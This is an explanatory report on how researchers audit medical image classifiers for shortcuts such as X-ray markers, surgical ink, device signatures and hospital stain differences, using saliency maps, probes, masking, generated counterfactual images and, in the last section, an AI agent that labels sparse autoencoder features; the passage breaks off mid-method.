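DeGrave and Janizek's team wanted to audit the published models, but developers had mostly shared instructions rather than the trained networks. The team therefore designed a representative model and varied it, eventually auditing hundreds of versions, as the two explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The main version was a DenseNet, like CheXNet.

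They assembled two datasets. The first copied the usual practice: 408 X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection, which volunteers had gathered from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 X-rays from the NIH. The second was meant to be safer. Its 1,596 COVID-19 images and 96,270 other images all came from the Valencia region of Spain, and the same research team had published both sets. However, the COVID-19 images came from several hospitals and the others from only one, and the two sets covered different periods. The researchers trained networks on each dataset and used the other as the external test. DeGrave and colleagues report these AUCs:

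| Training data | Internal test | External test |
|---|---|---|
| NIH and the public COVID-19 collection | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The authors say that half of the predictive performance disappeared on the external test. This makes sense if performance means the distance above chance, which fell from 0.49 to 0.26 for the first network. The Valencia networks lost more, about 60 percent, so collecting images from a single region had not solved the problem.

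They then tested other explanations for the drop. Large networks might be especially prone to learning accidental patterns, but two simpler models reached external AUCs of only 0.49 to 0.70. Their main network had also learned to predict 14 other findings, but a version that predicted only COVID-19 did no better externally (AUCs of 0.74 and 0.62).

The third possible explanation was that the two datasets posed different tasks because their labels meant different things. Journals tend to print X-rays that show the disease clearly. The Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with normal-looking lungs. The researchers relabeled the Valencia images so that a case counted as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. With the new labels, the external AUC was 0.74 instead of 0.70, a small difference given that it varied by 0.05 or more between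 training runs.

DeGrave and colleagues concluded that shortcuts were the best remaining explanation, but they had not ruled out that the external images were harder for other reasons, as Rueckel and colleagues suspected of theirs in Munich. The AUCs also don't show which shortcuts the networks used. The team did not compare its networks with radiologists, so any claim that they were as accurate as clinicians would be an assumption.

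### From highlighted regions to swapped markers

To find candidate cues, DeGrave and colleagues first made *saliency maps*, pictures marking the image regions that most influenced a prediction. Their method, Expected Gradients, compares an X-ray *x* with reference X-rays *x′*, here images without COVID-19 from the training data. It blends the two in varying proportions α and asks at each stage how much the model's output *f* would change if pixel *i* changed slightly. The importance of the pixel is the average

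φᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ]

over many references and many values of α. As a check, they replaced the tenth of the pixels with the highest importance in 100 X-rays, and this moved the output more than replacing random pixels did.

Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many also highlighted the markers that show left and right, arrows drawn for publication, the edges of the film, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely look for COVID-19 in any of these places. Janizek told the university's Allen School news site that a system can appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that its faults become clear only across many images.

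A saliency map shows which regions of an image affect a network's prediction, but not what about those regions matters. To investigate this, the researchers trained a CycleGAN, in which one network turned X-rays without COVID-19 into X-rays that looked as though they came from the COVID-19 collection, and another did the reverse. Two further networks were trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, which pushed the generators toward realistic results. Training also penalized differences between an original image and the version converted there and back, which discouraged needless changes.

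The generators made the lungs cloudier to add COVID-19 and clearer to remove it, as a radiologist would expect. They also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The classifiers usually switched to the opposite diagnosis when the researchers gave them these images. The images therefore served as *counterfactual images*, realistic edited versions that make a model change its prediction. But each image combined changes to the lungs, markers and borders, so the changes to the lungs alone could have caused the switch. Separating these effects required editing one feature at a time.

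DeGrave and colleagues took an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without, and swapped only their left-right markers. In another X-ray without COVID-19, they moved the shoulders and collarbones up to the top corners, where they tend to appear in the COVID-19 images. For each edit, they made 1,000 control edits with random patches of the same size. They report the model's output as log odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted probability of COVID-19. In the table below, the probabilities and the counts in the last column are calculated from their published log odds and p-values.

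| Edit | Log odds before and after | Probability before and after | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 image receives the other image's marker | 10.00 → 4.37 | 99.995% → 98.8% | 0 of 1,000 |
| Image without COVID-19 receives the other image's marker | −13.86 → −0.01 | 0.0001% → 49.8% | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved to the top corners | −11.24 → −4.77 | 0.001% → 0.8% | 4 of 1,000 |

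Almost none of the random patches used as controls had as much effect as the marker, so the seam and the missing pixels cannot explain the change. In the second row, a small letter multiplied the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million.

The edits also show that no single cue decided the outcome. The COVID-19 image remained firmly positive without its marker, the shoulder edit left the other image negative, and the strongest edit only brought the score to the halfway point. A network that combines several cues would be expected to behave this way, which makes negative results harder to interpret. If a network has learned both the marker and the borders, removing either one may change little, and a researcher who tried only that edit could wrongly conclude that the network does not use the removed cue. The table also describes individual images, so it does not show how often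 a marker would have this much influence.

DeGrave told the Allen School that doctors probably used such models rarely or never in clinical care, because they normally diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one of these models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether anyone used it to treat patients.

### Why a shortcut can survive a change of hospital

DeGrave and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2021. They argued that a network can pass an external test by using a shortcut that also works at the new hospital. This is more troubling than the drop in performance at new hospitals, which attracted most of the attention.

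To show that this could happen, they trained networks to recognize the patient's sex and the projection, and tested them on the other dataset. The external AUCs were all at least 0.949. A COVID-19 network could therefore detect these variables at an unfamiliar hospital, and if more men than women there had the disease, detecting sex would improve its performance. Shortcuts might therefore contribute to the external AUC of 0.76 too. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

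The experiment shows that a network can detect sex and projection at a new hospital, but not that the COVID-19 networks used them there. The make-up of the collections allows a rough estimate of how much each cue could have helped. In Valencia, the beam entered from the front in 58 percent of COVID-19 images and 5 percent of other images. By the formula for a yes-or-no cue, a projection rule that labels every X-ray taken from the front as COVID-19 would have an AUC of 0.77 there. In the first dataset, 26 percent of images in the COVID-19 collection and 40 percent of those from the NIH were taken from the front, so the same rule would have an AUC of 0.43. A network that had learned to use projection in either dataset would therefore have done worse in the other because of it.

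Sex does carry over. The share of women was 7.7 percentage points lower in the COVID-19 collection than in its counterpart in both datasets, but a rule based on sex alone would score just 0.54. (These are proportions for whole collections, and about a quarter of the images in the public COVID-19 collection did not show the disease.)

The patient's position is a better candidate for explaining some of the external AUC. The shoulders were higher in the COVID-19 images of both datasets, and the shoulder edit had shown that a network responded to this. Nobody measured how much of the external AUC it explains. The general argument still holds, but the estimate that real disease accounted for only a minority of these networks' performance is less certain, because it also assumes that shortcuts caused the entire drop in performance on external data.

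### Surgical ink around moles

Researchers can change the skin itself before photographing it. Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before they remove it, so ink may be more common in photographs of melanoma than in photographs of harmless moles. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested whether the ink affected a network already approved as a medical device in Europe. They compared images of the same 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink. They also cropped the inked images so that only the lesion remained.

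| Images | Melanomas detected | Harmless moles flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| With ink, then cropped | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

The ink raised the false positive rate from 16 to 54 percent, which could lead to dozens of unnecessary biopsies in a clinic. The AUC fell by much less because the ink raised the scores of both melanomas and harmless moles, leaving most of their ranking intact. It would probably have fallen further if only some of the lesions had been inked, because an inked harmless mole could then outrank a melanoma without ink.

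The ink was drawn on real skin, so there was no edge from digital editing for the network to detect. But the comparison lacked a control mark, such as a line in a color that surgeons do not use. Winkler and colleagues suggest that the network had seen many inked melanomas during training. That is plausible, but any unfamiliar object might also have raised the scores. The cropping result does not rule this out, because cropping removed everything around the mole, not only the ink, and cropped images gave better results than images that had never had ink. The paper describes such networks as performing at the level of dermatologists, but that claim rests on earlier studies. The ink experiment tested only the network, not dermatologists.

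### Where the ruler story comes from

The often repeated ruler story, which Kelly and colleagues include in their review, comes from the Stanford team that described the network involved in 2017. Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist on the team, says in Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor* that the algorithm was more likely to classify an image as cancer if it contained a ruler. His colleague Justin Ko told Cancerworld more cautiously that it "appeared more likely" to do so. Both attribute this to the link between rulers and cancer in their dataset. Writers who want a scholarly reference usually cite *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, the team's short reply to two letters about such classifiers (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018).

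Neither Novoa nor Ko says how many images contained rulers, how much the scores differed, or whether anyone had added a ruler to a photograph or removed one.

A perfect classifier would also be "more likely" to label an image with a ruler as cancer if more of those images showed cancer. Suppose that 40 percent of the lesions photographed with a ruler are malignant, compared with 10 percent of the others. A classifier that ignored rulers and made no mistakes would call 40 percent of the first group malignant and 10 percent of the second. To demonstrate a shortcut, the team would have needed to compare lesions with the same diagnosis, or to photograph the same lesion with and without a ruler, as Winkler and colleagues did with ink.

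The Stanford team may have made such a comparison informally, and the ink experiment makes their account believable. But the ruler story is better treated as an anecdote from people in a position to know than as a measured result.

The team measured the network's accuracy but published no measurement of the shortcut. According to Dermatology Times, 21 board-certified dermatologists classified 300 images as benign or malignant and said whether they would take a biopsy or reassure the patient. The network did about as well as the dermatologists, although some of them did better.

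### Hiding the diseased region

Another kind of edit removes the evidence a clinician would use. If the model still succeeds, it must be using something else. In the X-ray study described earlier, Sourget and colleagues hid the lungs in two ways. One mask followed the lungs' outline exactly, and the other was a rectangle that also hid most of the heart. They trained separate networks on the whole images and on each masked version.

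If a network trained on X-rays with the lungs removed can still detect effusion, the rest of the image must contain useful information. But a network trained on whole images might not use that information. To test whether it does, researchers have to give it the masked images without retraining it. When Sourget and colleagues did this, the network's AUC for effusion was 0.86 with the lungs hidden along their outline and 0.47 with only the lungs visible.

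The network may have scored an AUC of 0.47 because lungs on a black background looked like nothing it had seen in training, rather than because it ignored the lungs altogether. With a rectangle around the lungs, which also shows the heart and the tissue at the lungs' edges, the AUC was 0.91. Some of the fluid probably shows in that extra tissue. The figure of 0.86 is harder to dismiss, because the network did well even though unfamiliar images should have made it worse.

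The researchers also asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to read 75 X-rays, three for each combination of condition and masking. There were 35 instances of disease among the images with hidden lungs, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart, which the closely fitting mask had left visible.

This is good evidence that the networks used cues a clinician would not recognize, but weaker evidence that what remained of the images held no medical signs. Some of the networks had trained on thousands of masked X-rays, while the resident had practiced on ten images. The resident was also not told the projection, and found even complete images difficult without it. The study did not compare the resident's accuracy with the networks' on the same scale, and one reader is too few to establish clinician-level performance.

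The external results have a similar weakness. Networks trained on images with a box over the lungs had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.58 on NIH X-rays, compared with 0.56 to 0.72 for networks trained on whole images. Their cues may have been specific to the Spanish hospital. But the NIH images were unmasked, so for these networks both the hospital and the kind of image differed from those in training.

The glaucoma networks had seemed more reliable because they did well when only the optic disc was visible, but a network can depend on the correct region and still use the wrong feature of it. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images but not in the healthy ones, the AUC rose to 1.0. The networks evidently responded to the size of the cutout, and they may also respond to the size of the disc, which is not a sign of glaucoma on its own. Doctors tend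 to make a related mistake, overlooking glaucoma in small discs and suspecting it in large ones.

Areas outside the expected region can contain real signs of disease, so treating them all as irrelevant is also a mistake. Sourget and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks detected glaucoma well with the optic disc hidden. Glaucoma also thins the layer of nerve fibers around the disc, so those networks may have used a real sign of the disease. Masking can show that a model doesn't need a region, but someone with medical knowledge still has to judge what the rest of the image contains.

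### A device signature that survived correction

Someone had to suspect the ink or the left-right marker before testing it. Generated images partly avoid this, because the generator can alter features that nobody had proposed. Physicians have since used such images to audit dermatology classifiers. But some cues are spread thinly across the whole image, so there may be no object to remove.

Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied such a cue in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and records the ultrasound that tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. The resulting images can show blood and its oxygen content. The researchers examined four machines of the same commercial model and found that each had its own signature, made up of differences in laser energy, sensor noise and the probe's membrane.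 In images of people, one machine also produced faint rings, and broken or badly timed sensors left streaks.

They tried to remove the signatures by realigning sensors that had responded too early, filtering the ring-shaped noise, averaging repeated frames, filling in missing data from broken sensors using neighboring ones, and shifting every image so that the skin lay at the same depth. This made the visible differences much smaller, but a network trained on the corrected images could still tell two of the machines apart with an AUC of 1.0. Even when given only a square of tissue three millimeters wide, the network had an AUC of 0.98 with several wavelengths of light and 0.74 with one.

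Bender and colleagues then tested whether a disease classifier would use the signature. The two machines had scanned 142 healthy volunteers and 153 patients with peripheral artery disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the blood supply to the legs. Since they could not remove the cue, they varied how well it predicted the disease, much as Zech and colleagues had done with hospitals. Every training set contained 96 people, half of them ill and half scanned on each machine. The phi coefficient, φ, measures the strength of the link between machine and disease. With these equal halves, it is the share of people scanned on the first machine who were ill minus the same share for the second. At φ = 0.5, for example, 36 of the 48 people scanned on the first machine were ill, compared with 12 of the 48 on the second.

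Predicting from the machine alone would give an AUC of (1 + |φ|)/2, or 0.75 in this example. The disease was hard to detect, with an AUC of about 0.77, so the machine was almost as informative and much easier to recognize.

The networks used the link between machine and illness to make their predictions. Those trained with φ = −0.5 performed well only when the test data had an equally strong or stronger link in the same direction, and their AUC fell steadily as the link weakened and reversed. Networks trained with no link performed about equally well whatever the link in the test data. The bias was already noticeable at a strength of 0.25, where 30 of 48 people were ill on one machine and 18 of 48 on the other, an imbalance that could easily arise if two hospitals saw different patients. At φ = 1 or −1, the predictions depended entirely on the machine. Heat maps also shifted toward areas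 with no diagnostic value, including the space above the skin and an arc that matched the ring-shaped noise.

The test set had only 64 people, 16 for each combination of machine and health, and the researchers reweighted these four groups to calculate results for different values of φ. The two machines were different versions of the same model, one with European certification and one without, so identical machines might have weaker signatures. But a transformer, a newer type of network, showed the same pattern. No clinicians read the images, so nobody knows how an AUC of 0.77 compares with expert performance.

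Networks trained on balanced data still encoded which machine took an image, especially in their early layers. But the sensitivity of their predictions was about the same for both machines, and so was the specificity.

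## Explanations and internal features examined by physicians

An auditor with no particular cue in mind can search for one by reading variables from the model's internal features, mapping the pixels that influence its score, or generating altered images and asking physicians what changed. Some of these methods give no evidence that the model relies on the cue, while others come close to a controlled edit.

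### Reading variables from internal features

To probe for the patient's sex, a researcher takes the list of numbers *h*(*x*), often several hundred long, that the frozen network computes from each scan *x*, and fits a formula to the patients' recorded sex, such as

probability of male = σ(*w* · *h*(*x*) + *b*)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the fitting adjusts only the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The calculation doesn't use the network's diagnosis, so a probe can show that the features encode a piece of information but not that the diagnosis relies on it. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, because the features may hold it in a form that a weighted sum can't detect.

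Other detectors of encoding can raise false alarms. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combined probes with other detectors and benchmarked 13 of them. Three always raised an alarm on artificial features that contained no demographic signal. On features from seven networks given CheXpert X-rays, six to eight of the 13 detectors flagged patient sex. With the three unreliable detectors excluded, three to five of the remaining ten flagged sex. For age and for race, three or four of the ten did. The toolkit is meant to detect shortcuts, but its formal criterion is that the features still carry information about sex once the diagnosis is known, which this report calls encoding.

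The best-known evidence of hidden information in scans comes from Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. They trained whole networks to predict patients' self-reported race, rather than probing a disease model. The AUC was 0.94 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from the training hospitals and 0.96 to 0.98 on those from other hospitals. It was 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms. According to the paper, radiologists widely believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from a scan, but it reports no test of whether they can.

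The team checked whether the networks were predicting race from another characteristic that differs between racial groups. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and breast density with 0.54. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65 at most. The result was less clear for a network trained on data in which diseases were equally common in each group, which reached only 0.75. Balancing the data may have left too few images, or disease may have contributed to the predictions.

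The researchers also failed to find where in the images the information was. When they filtered out all but the fine detail, the network still did well on images that the radiologists could not recognize as X-rays. It usually did almost as well with one ninth of the picture as with the whole. Covering the regions that saliency maps highlighted lowered the AUC, but never below 0.67.

The study shows that a disease network could learn to recognize race. Gichoya and colleagues write that models "appear to make use of this capability", but their experiments did not test whether disease networks use race, and they acknowledge that they established no new disparities between groups. The finding may not extend to every kind of scan. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, but they predicted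 race less well and did not generalize well to another institution. The researchers concluded that those networks had inferred race from known confounders.

### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Pathology research has gone further in linking what a model encodes to the mistakes that result. Pathology foundation models turn small squares of a stained tissue slide into features, which developers then use to build classifiers. Laboratories differ in their stains and scanners, so the features may reflect the medical center as well as the tissue.

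*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) measured whether models' features reflect cancer type more strongly than medical center. For a given image, it took the 50 images with the most similar features and divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same center. Only one of the ten models tested, Virchow2, had a ratio above 1. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) notes in its review of this work that, for all but one model, the center could be predicted from the features with 93 to 99 percent accuracy.

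Kömen and colleagues then built PathoROB, a larger public benchmark covering 28 biological classes, such as tissue and cancer types, from 34 medical centers. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes PathoROB's main score, the robustness index, as a measure of how much the images a model represents similarly tend to share a biological class rather than a medical center. The 20 models tested scored between 0.463 and 0.877, where 1 is full robustness. Models trained on more data tended to score higher.

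The robustness index is evidence only of encoding, because it describes how a model arranges its features before anyone builds a classifier on them. Another part of the benchmark provides evidence of downstream error by measuring how much accuracy classifiers built on the features lose across centers. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that some loss remained even after the researchers standardized the stain colors and corrected the features for differences between centers. The earlier study of ten models found that classification errors could be traced to images of a different class from the same center. This is closer to evidence of reliance, because the hospital's signature explains particular wrong answers.

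*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) supports the connection. It introduced a new measure of feature robustness, tested it on 20 models, and found that it closely tracked how much shortcut learning occurred in classifiers built on them. Because this relation is across models, a poor score is a reason to test a particular classifier but doesn't prove that it uses a shortcut. Extra training can also weaken the signatures. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), it raised the robustness index of every model by 0.048 to 0.366 and brought most of them toward 0.9. These benchmarks don't show how any of the models compares with a pathologist, because they only compare models with one another.

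### What a saliency map can miss

A saliency map is based on the model's actual prediction, which brings it nearer to reliance than a probe. The simplest kind reuses the calculation from training. Instead of asking how the loss would change if a weight changed, the program asks how the disease score *f* would change if pixel *i* became slightly brighter:

sᵢ = |∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ|

A gradient saliency map measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the model's score, then colors the pixels with the largest values. SmoothGrad averages such maps over many copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated Gradients is similar to the Expected Gradients method from the COVID-19 study, but blends the image with a single blank one. Grad-CAM works near the end of the network. It weights each grid of feature responses by its influence on the score and adds the grids together to produce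 a coarse map of regions.

Any of these methods can miss a shortcut. A map describes one image, so it can't highlight a marker that the image doesn't contain. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, so a cue may appear unimportant if the score stays the same until the cue has almost disappeared. Some methods also tend to underrate dark areas, which is a problem for melanomas because they are usually dark. If the cue is the lighting, the map highlights the whole image, which gives the auditor very little information. Even a map that highlights the right place doesn't identify the cue, as in the COVID-19 study.

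Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the maps on networks in which they had planted shortcuts. Some networks estimated a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, and others graded knee arthritis. The researchers added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to all training images of one class. To confirm the shortcut, they added the cue to images the network had placed in other classes. They counted a network as relying on the cue if this switched more than 85 percent of its predictions to the class the cue had marked in training, and as clean if none of the cues switched more than 10 percent.

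They compared each saliency map with an ideal map that highlighted only the cue, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical and 0.5 to 0.7 means moderately alike. These are the scores when the tag was in the image:

| Method | Bone age, network relies on tag | Bone age, clean network | Knee, network relies on tag | Knee, clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
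| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they highlighted it almost as much when the network did not. For SmoothGrad on knee images, there was practically no difference. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude that a sound model relied on it. With the blurred background, none of the methods worked reliably.

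The researchers also made maps of images without the tag, because an auditor who doesn't know about the tag might examine such images. For three of the four methods, the maps of the tag-reliant networks only weakly resembled those of clean networks (0.32 to 0.39). This difference could alert an auditor who had a clean network for comparison, but auditors usually don't have one, and an odd-looking map of a knee gives them no reason to suspect a hospital tag.

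Adebayo and colleagues studied how people respond to such explanations by asking 200 participants whether they would recommend a classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). When the classifier relied on a planted cue and participants had not been warned about such cues, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with one, which indicates hesitation rather than rejection. The only group to reject the classifier, with a median of 2, had been warned and used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a prediction responds to a concept the user has defined in advance. The classifier sorted dogs by breed and the participants were not recruited as physicians, so radiologists might do better with X-rays. The study did not compare its X-ray networks with clinicians.

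*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed another way to score explanations when the user does not know the cue, and argued more optimistically that some kinds of explanation may be effective. The disagreement is partly about what counts as detection. It is much easier to measure a difference between two models' explanations than to get a person to notice that something is wrong.

### Comparing maps across a whole test set

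*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (December 2025) introduced OSCAR, a method that replaces the inspection of single saliency maps with statistics. Suppose an auditor suspects that a network for detecting pleural effusion uses the patient's sex. The auditor trains two more networks, one to detect effusion from data balanced by sex, which serves as the missing clean model, and one to predict sex. OSCAR makes a saliency map of every test image for each of the three networks, divides the maps into regions and ranks the regions by importance. Each network's profile consists of the regions' median ranks across the test set.

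If the suspect network uses sex, its profile should resemble that of the sex predictor. Some resemblance is innocent, though. Breast tissue overlies the lower lungs on an X-ray, and fluid also collects there, so both networks have reason to use that area. A partial correlation removes the resemblance that the balanced network already accounts for. Writing T for the test network, S for the sex predictor and B for the balanced network, the usual formula is

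r(T,S given B) = (r_TS − r_TB · r_SB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_SB²))

With hypothetical correlations of 0.6 between T and S, 0.7 between T and B, and 0.5 between S and B, the result is 0.25 / 0.62 = 0.40. If the correlation between T and S were 0.35 instead, the result would be zero, and the balanced network would explain all of the resemblance.

In experiments on chest X-rays and on brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, the correlations rose and fell with the strength of the link between sex and diagnosis in the training data. They remained stable when the researchers retrained the networks or divided the images differently. Weakening the regions the method identified reduced the performance gap between groups, which is some evidence that those regions mattered. The researchers describe the main evidence as correlational.

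OSCAR can locate a cue that people cannot see, without anyone marking the suspicious region beforehand. But the auditor must name the attribute and have it recorded for every patient, so the method would not discover a shortcut that no one had thought to record. All three models are networks, and the comparison provides no information about clinician-level accuracy.

### Five skin classifiers and two dermatologists

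The three researchers behind the COVID-19 study later worked with two dermatologists on a method that does not require a list of suspected features. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used it to audit five skin cancer classifiers in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, a preprint from May 2023. The journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, appeared in December 2023.

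Two of the classifiers, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, were smartphone apps for consumers. DeepDerm reproduced the Stanford network from the ruler story and was trained on the same images. ModelDerm was an academic classifier from 2018, and regulators later approved a newer version for use in Europe. The fifth, SIIM-ISIC, was a smaller imitation of the model that won a 2020 melanoma competition.

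The team did not compare the classifiers with dermatologists. The original Stanford network had done about as well as dermatologists in its own test, but it is only an assumption that DeepDerm would too. None of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on a set of 282 photographs that they could not have trained on. The set included many darker skin tones and rare conditions, and its lesions were probably more difficult than usual, since doctors had biopsied each one.

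The team had tried three kinds of saliency map on the SIIM-ISIC classifier but learned only that it might be using the lesion. Su-In Lee, who co-led the study, said in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* that the cues that matter in dermatology overlap and often differ in color or texture rather than position.

The researchers therefore trained generators to produce counterfactual images. A generator *G* receives a photograph *x* and a target *c* from 0 to 9, which stands for a range of the classifier's output *f*. A target of 0 means an output below 0.1, 1 means an output between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. The generator is trained to make images that the classifier scores near the middle of the target range, *f*(*G*(*x*, *c*)) ≈ *c*/10 + 0.05. As in the COVID-19 study, it is also trained to make images that look real and that it can turn back into roughly the original photograph.

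The generator made two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Any difference between the two was a cue the classifier might have used.

An earlier form of this technique could also change features that the classifier did not use, which could mislead an auditor. The team demonstrated this with a red dot. They trained a classifier on images without the dot, so the classifier was unlikely to depend on it, and then added the dot to every melanoma in the generator's training data. The earlier technique changed the dot when it was used to generate an image with a different diagnosis. It favored new images that resembled real images with the same score, whereas the team's version required only that they resemble real images in general. The team's version did not change the dot.

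They trained ten generators, one for each of the five classifiers on ordinary photographs and one for each on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. The audit used 92 ordinary photographs and 100 dermoscopic images, making 960 pairs across the five classifiers.

Two board-certified dermatologists examined the pairs independently, without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which image it had called malignant. This blinding was important because both had co-authored the study. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma and recorded every difference they saw. They first described the differences in their own words. The team later turned these descriptions into a standard list, to which the dermatologists could add new terms.

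| Cue | Effect on the classifiers | Use by dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Toward melanoma in all five, except ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Suggests melanoma |
| Atypical pigment network | Toward melanoma in DeepDerm, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection | Suggests melanoma |
| More colors in the lesion | Usually toward melanoma | Suggests melanoma |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Toward benign in DeepDerm, toward melanoma in Scanoma | No established use |
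| More visible grooves in the surrounding skin | Toward benign in Scanoma and ModelDerm | No established use |
| Hair | Usually toward benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes toward melanoma in ordinary photographs | No established use |

Darker pigmentation of the lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs, so the models did rely partly on the same signs as experts. They also depended on the skin around the lesion, but the same feature often had opposite effects on different classifiers, which would be surprising if the surrounding skin carried a consistent sign of disease. Some of these cues may still be informative, since brown spots can reflect sun exposure, a risk factor for melanoma, and hair or grooves can indicate where on the body the lesion is. Pinkness is harder to justify as a cue because it often covered the whole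 image evenly, as a change in lighting would.

In ordinary photographs, the second most frequent difference was darker surrounding skin, which always shifted the prediction toward melanoma. This effect was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. It is unclear from the generated images whether the darkening reflects skin tone or lighting. Reliance on either would be a problem for patients with dark skin, since cameras are often designed to reproduce light skin well.

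The team measured agreement on the more suspicious image with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Guessing would match the classifier about half the time, so κ is roughly twice the observed agreement minus 1. A κ of 0.5 would mean agreement on three pairs out of four. The preprint plots κ for each dermatologist but does not give the numbers. κ was negative for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, so the dermatologists chose the opposite image more often than not. ModelDerm had never trained on such images. Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists on both types of image, although others among the five classifiers were more accurate at detecting melanoma.

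The generators, like those in the COVID-19 study, can change several features at once, so the team tested one cue directly by shifting the color of all 20,260 dermoscopic images in its collection. Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's scores by as much as 0.17 and raised Scanoma's, as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. This evidence is as strong as that from swapped markers, but it covers only color. No reliable technique existed for adding an atypical pigment network without changing anything else, so the evidence for the other cues depends on the generators.

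How often the dermatologists noted a cue also does not reliably indicate how strongly it affected a model. They reported pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42 percent of pairs, but the color shift had its largest effect on DeepDerm. The audit could miss cues that people have no words for and objects that rarely appear in the images.

The method explained some individual mistakes. Scanoma classified one harmless lesion as malignant partly because of its dark color and atypical pigment network, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have biopsied it too. It classified another harmless lesion as malignant partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves. Both errors count equally in an accuracy score, but a dermatologist would be likely to make only the first.

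Other groups have developed similar methods. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes a Google framework in which a panel from several disciplines interprets the generated images. For retinal scans, *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* used diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator, to add or remove signs of disease while preserving the patient's blood vessels and optic disc. Experts judged the results realistic. More realistic images remove one source of error, but someone still has to decide whether each change is a medical sign.

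### AI agents in place of the physician

Physicians have limited time for such audits, and the two dermatologists needed about half an hour for every 20 pairs. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (November 2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues had AI agents do the judging, and the agents examined a model's internal features instead of generated images.

The team used RAD-DINO, a chest X-ray foundation model that produces 768 numbers per image, and trained a simple classifier on those numbers to detect pneumothorax. Drains were a perfect shortcut in the 1,152 training X-rays, because half showed both a pneumothorax and a drain and half showed neither. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, re-expressed RAD-DINO's output as combinations of 12,288 features, with only 64 active at a time. Such features are often easier to interpret than the original numbers. The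 researchers kept the 120 features that best separated the training images with pneumothorax from those without.

An agent based on the language model Claude Opus 5.5 then described what each feature highlighted and scored it from 0 to 10. One version of the agent looked only for tubes and lines, and the other looked for anything that was not itself evidence of pneumothorax. They gave scores of at least 8 to 24 and 38 features, respectively. The second version also found drains, along with heart monitor leads, text printed on the film and image borders. Neither version received any drain labels.

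These scores are opinions about what a feature shows. To test whether the features mattered, Fel and colleagues used them to find the directions in RAD-DINO's output along which suspicious images differed from the rest. They then retrained the classifier with a penalty for depending on those directions. For a classifier with weights *w* and a single direction *v*, one form of the penalty is proportional to (*w* · *v*)², which is zero when moving along *v* does not change the classifier's score.

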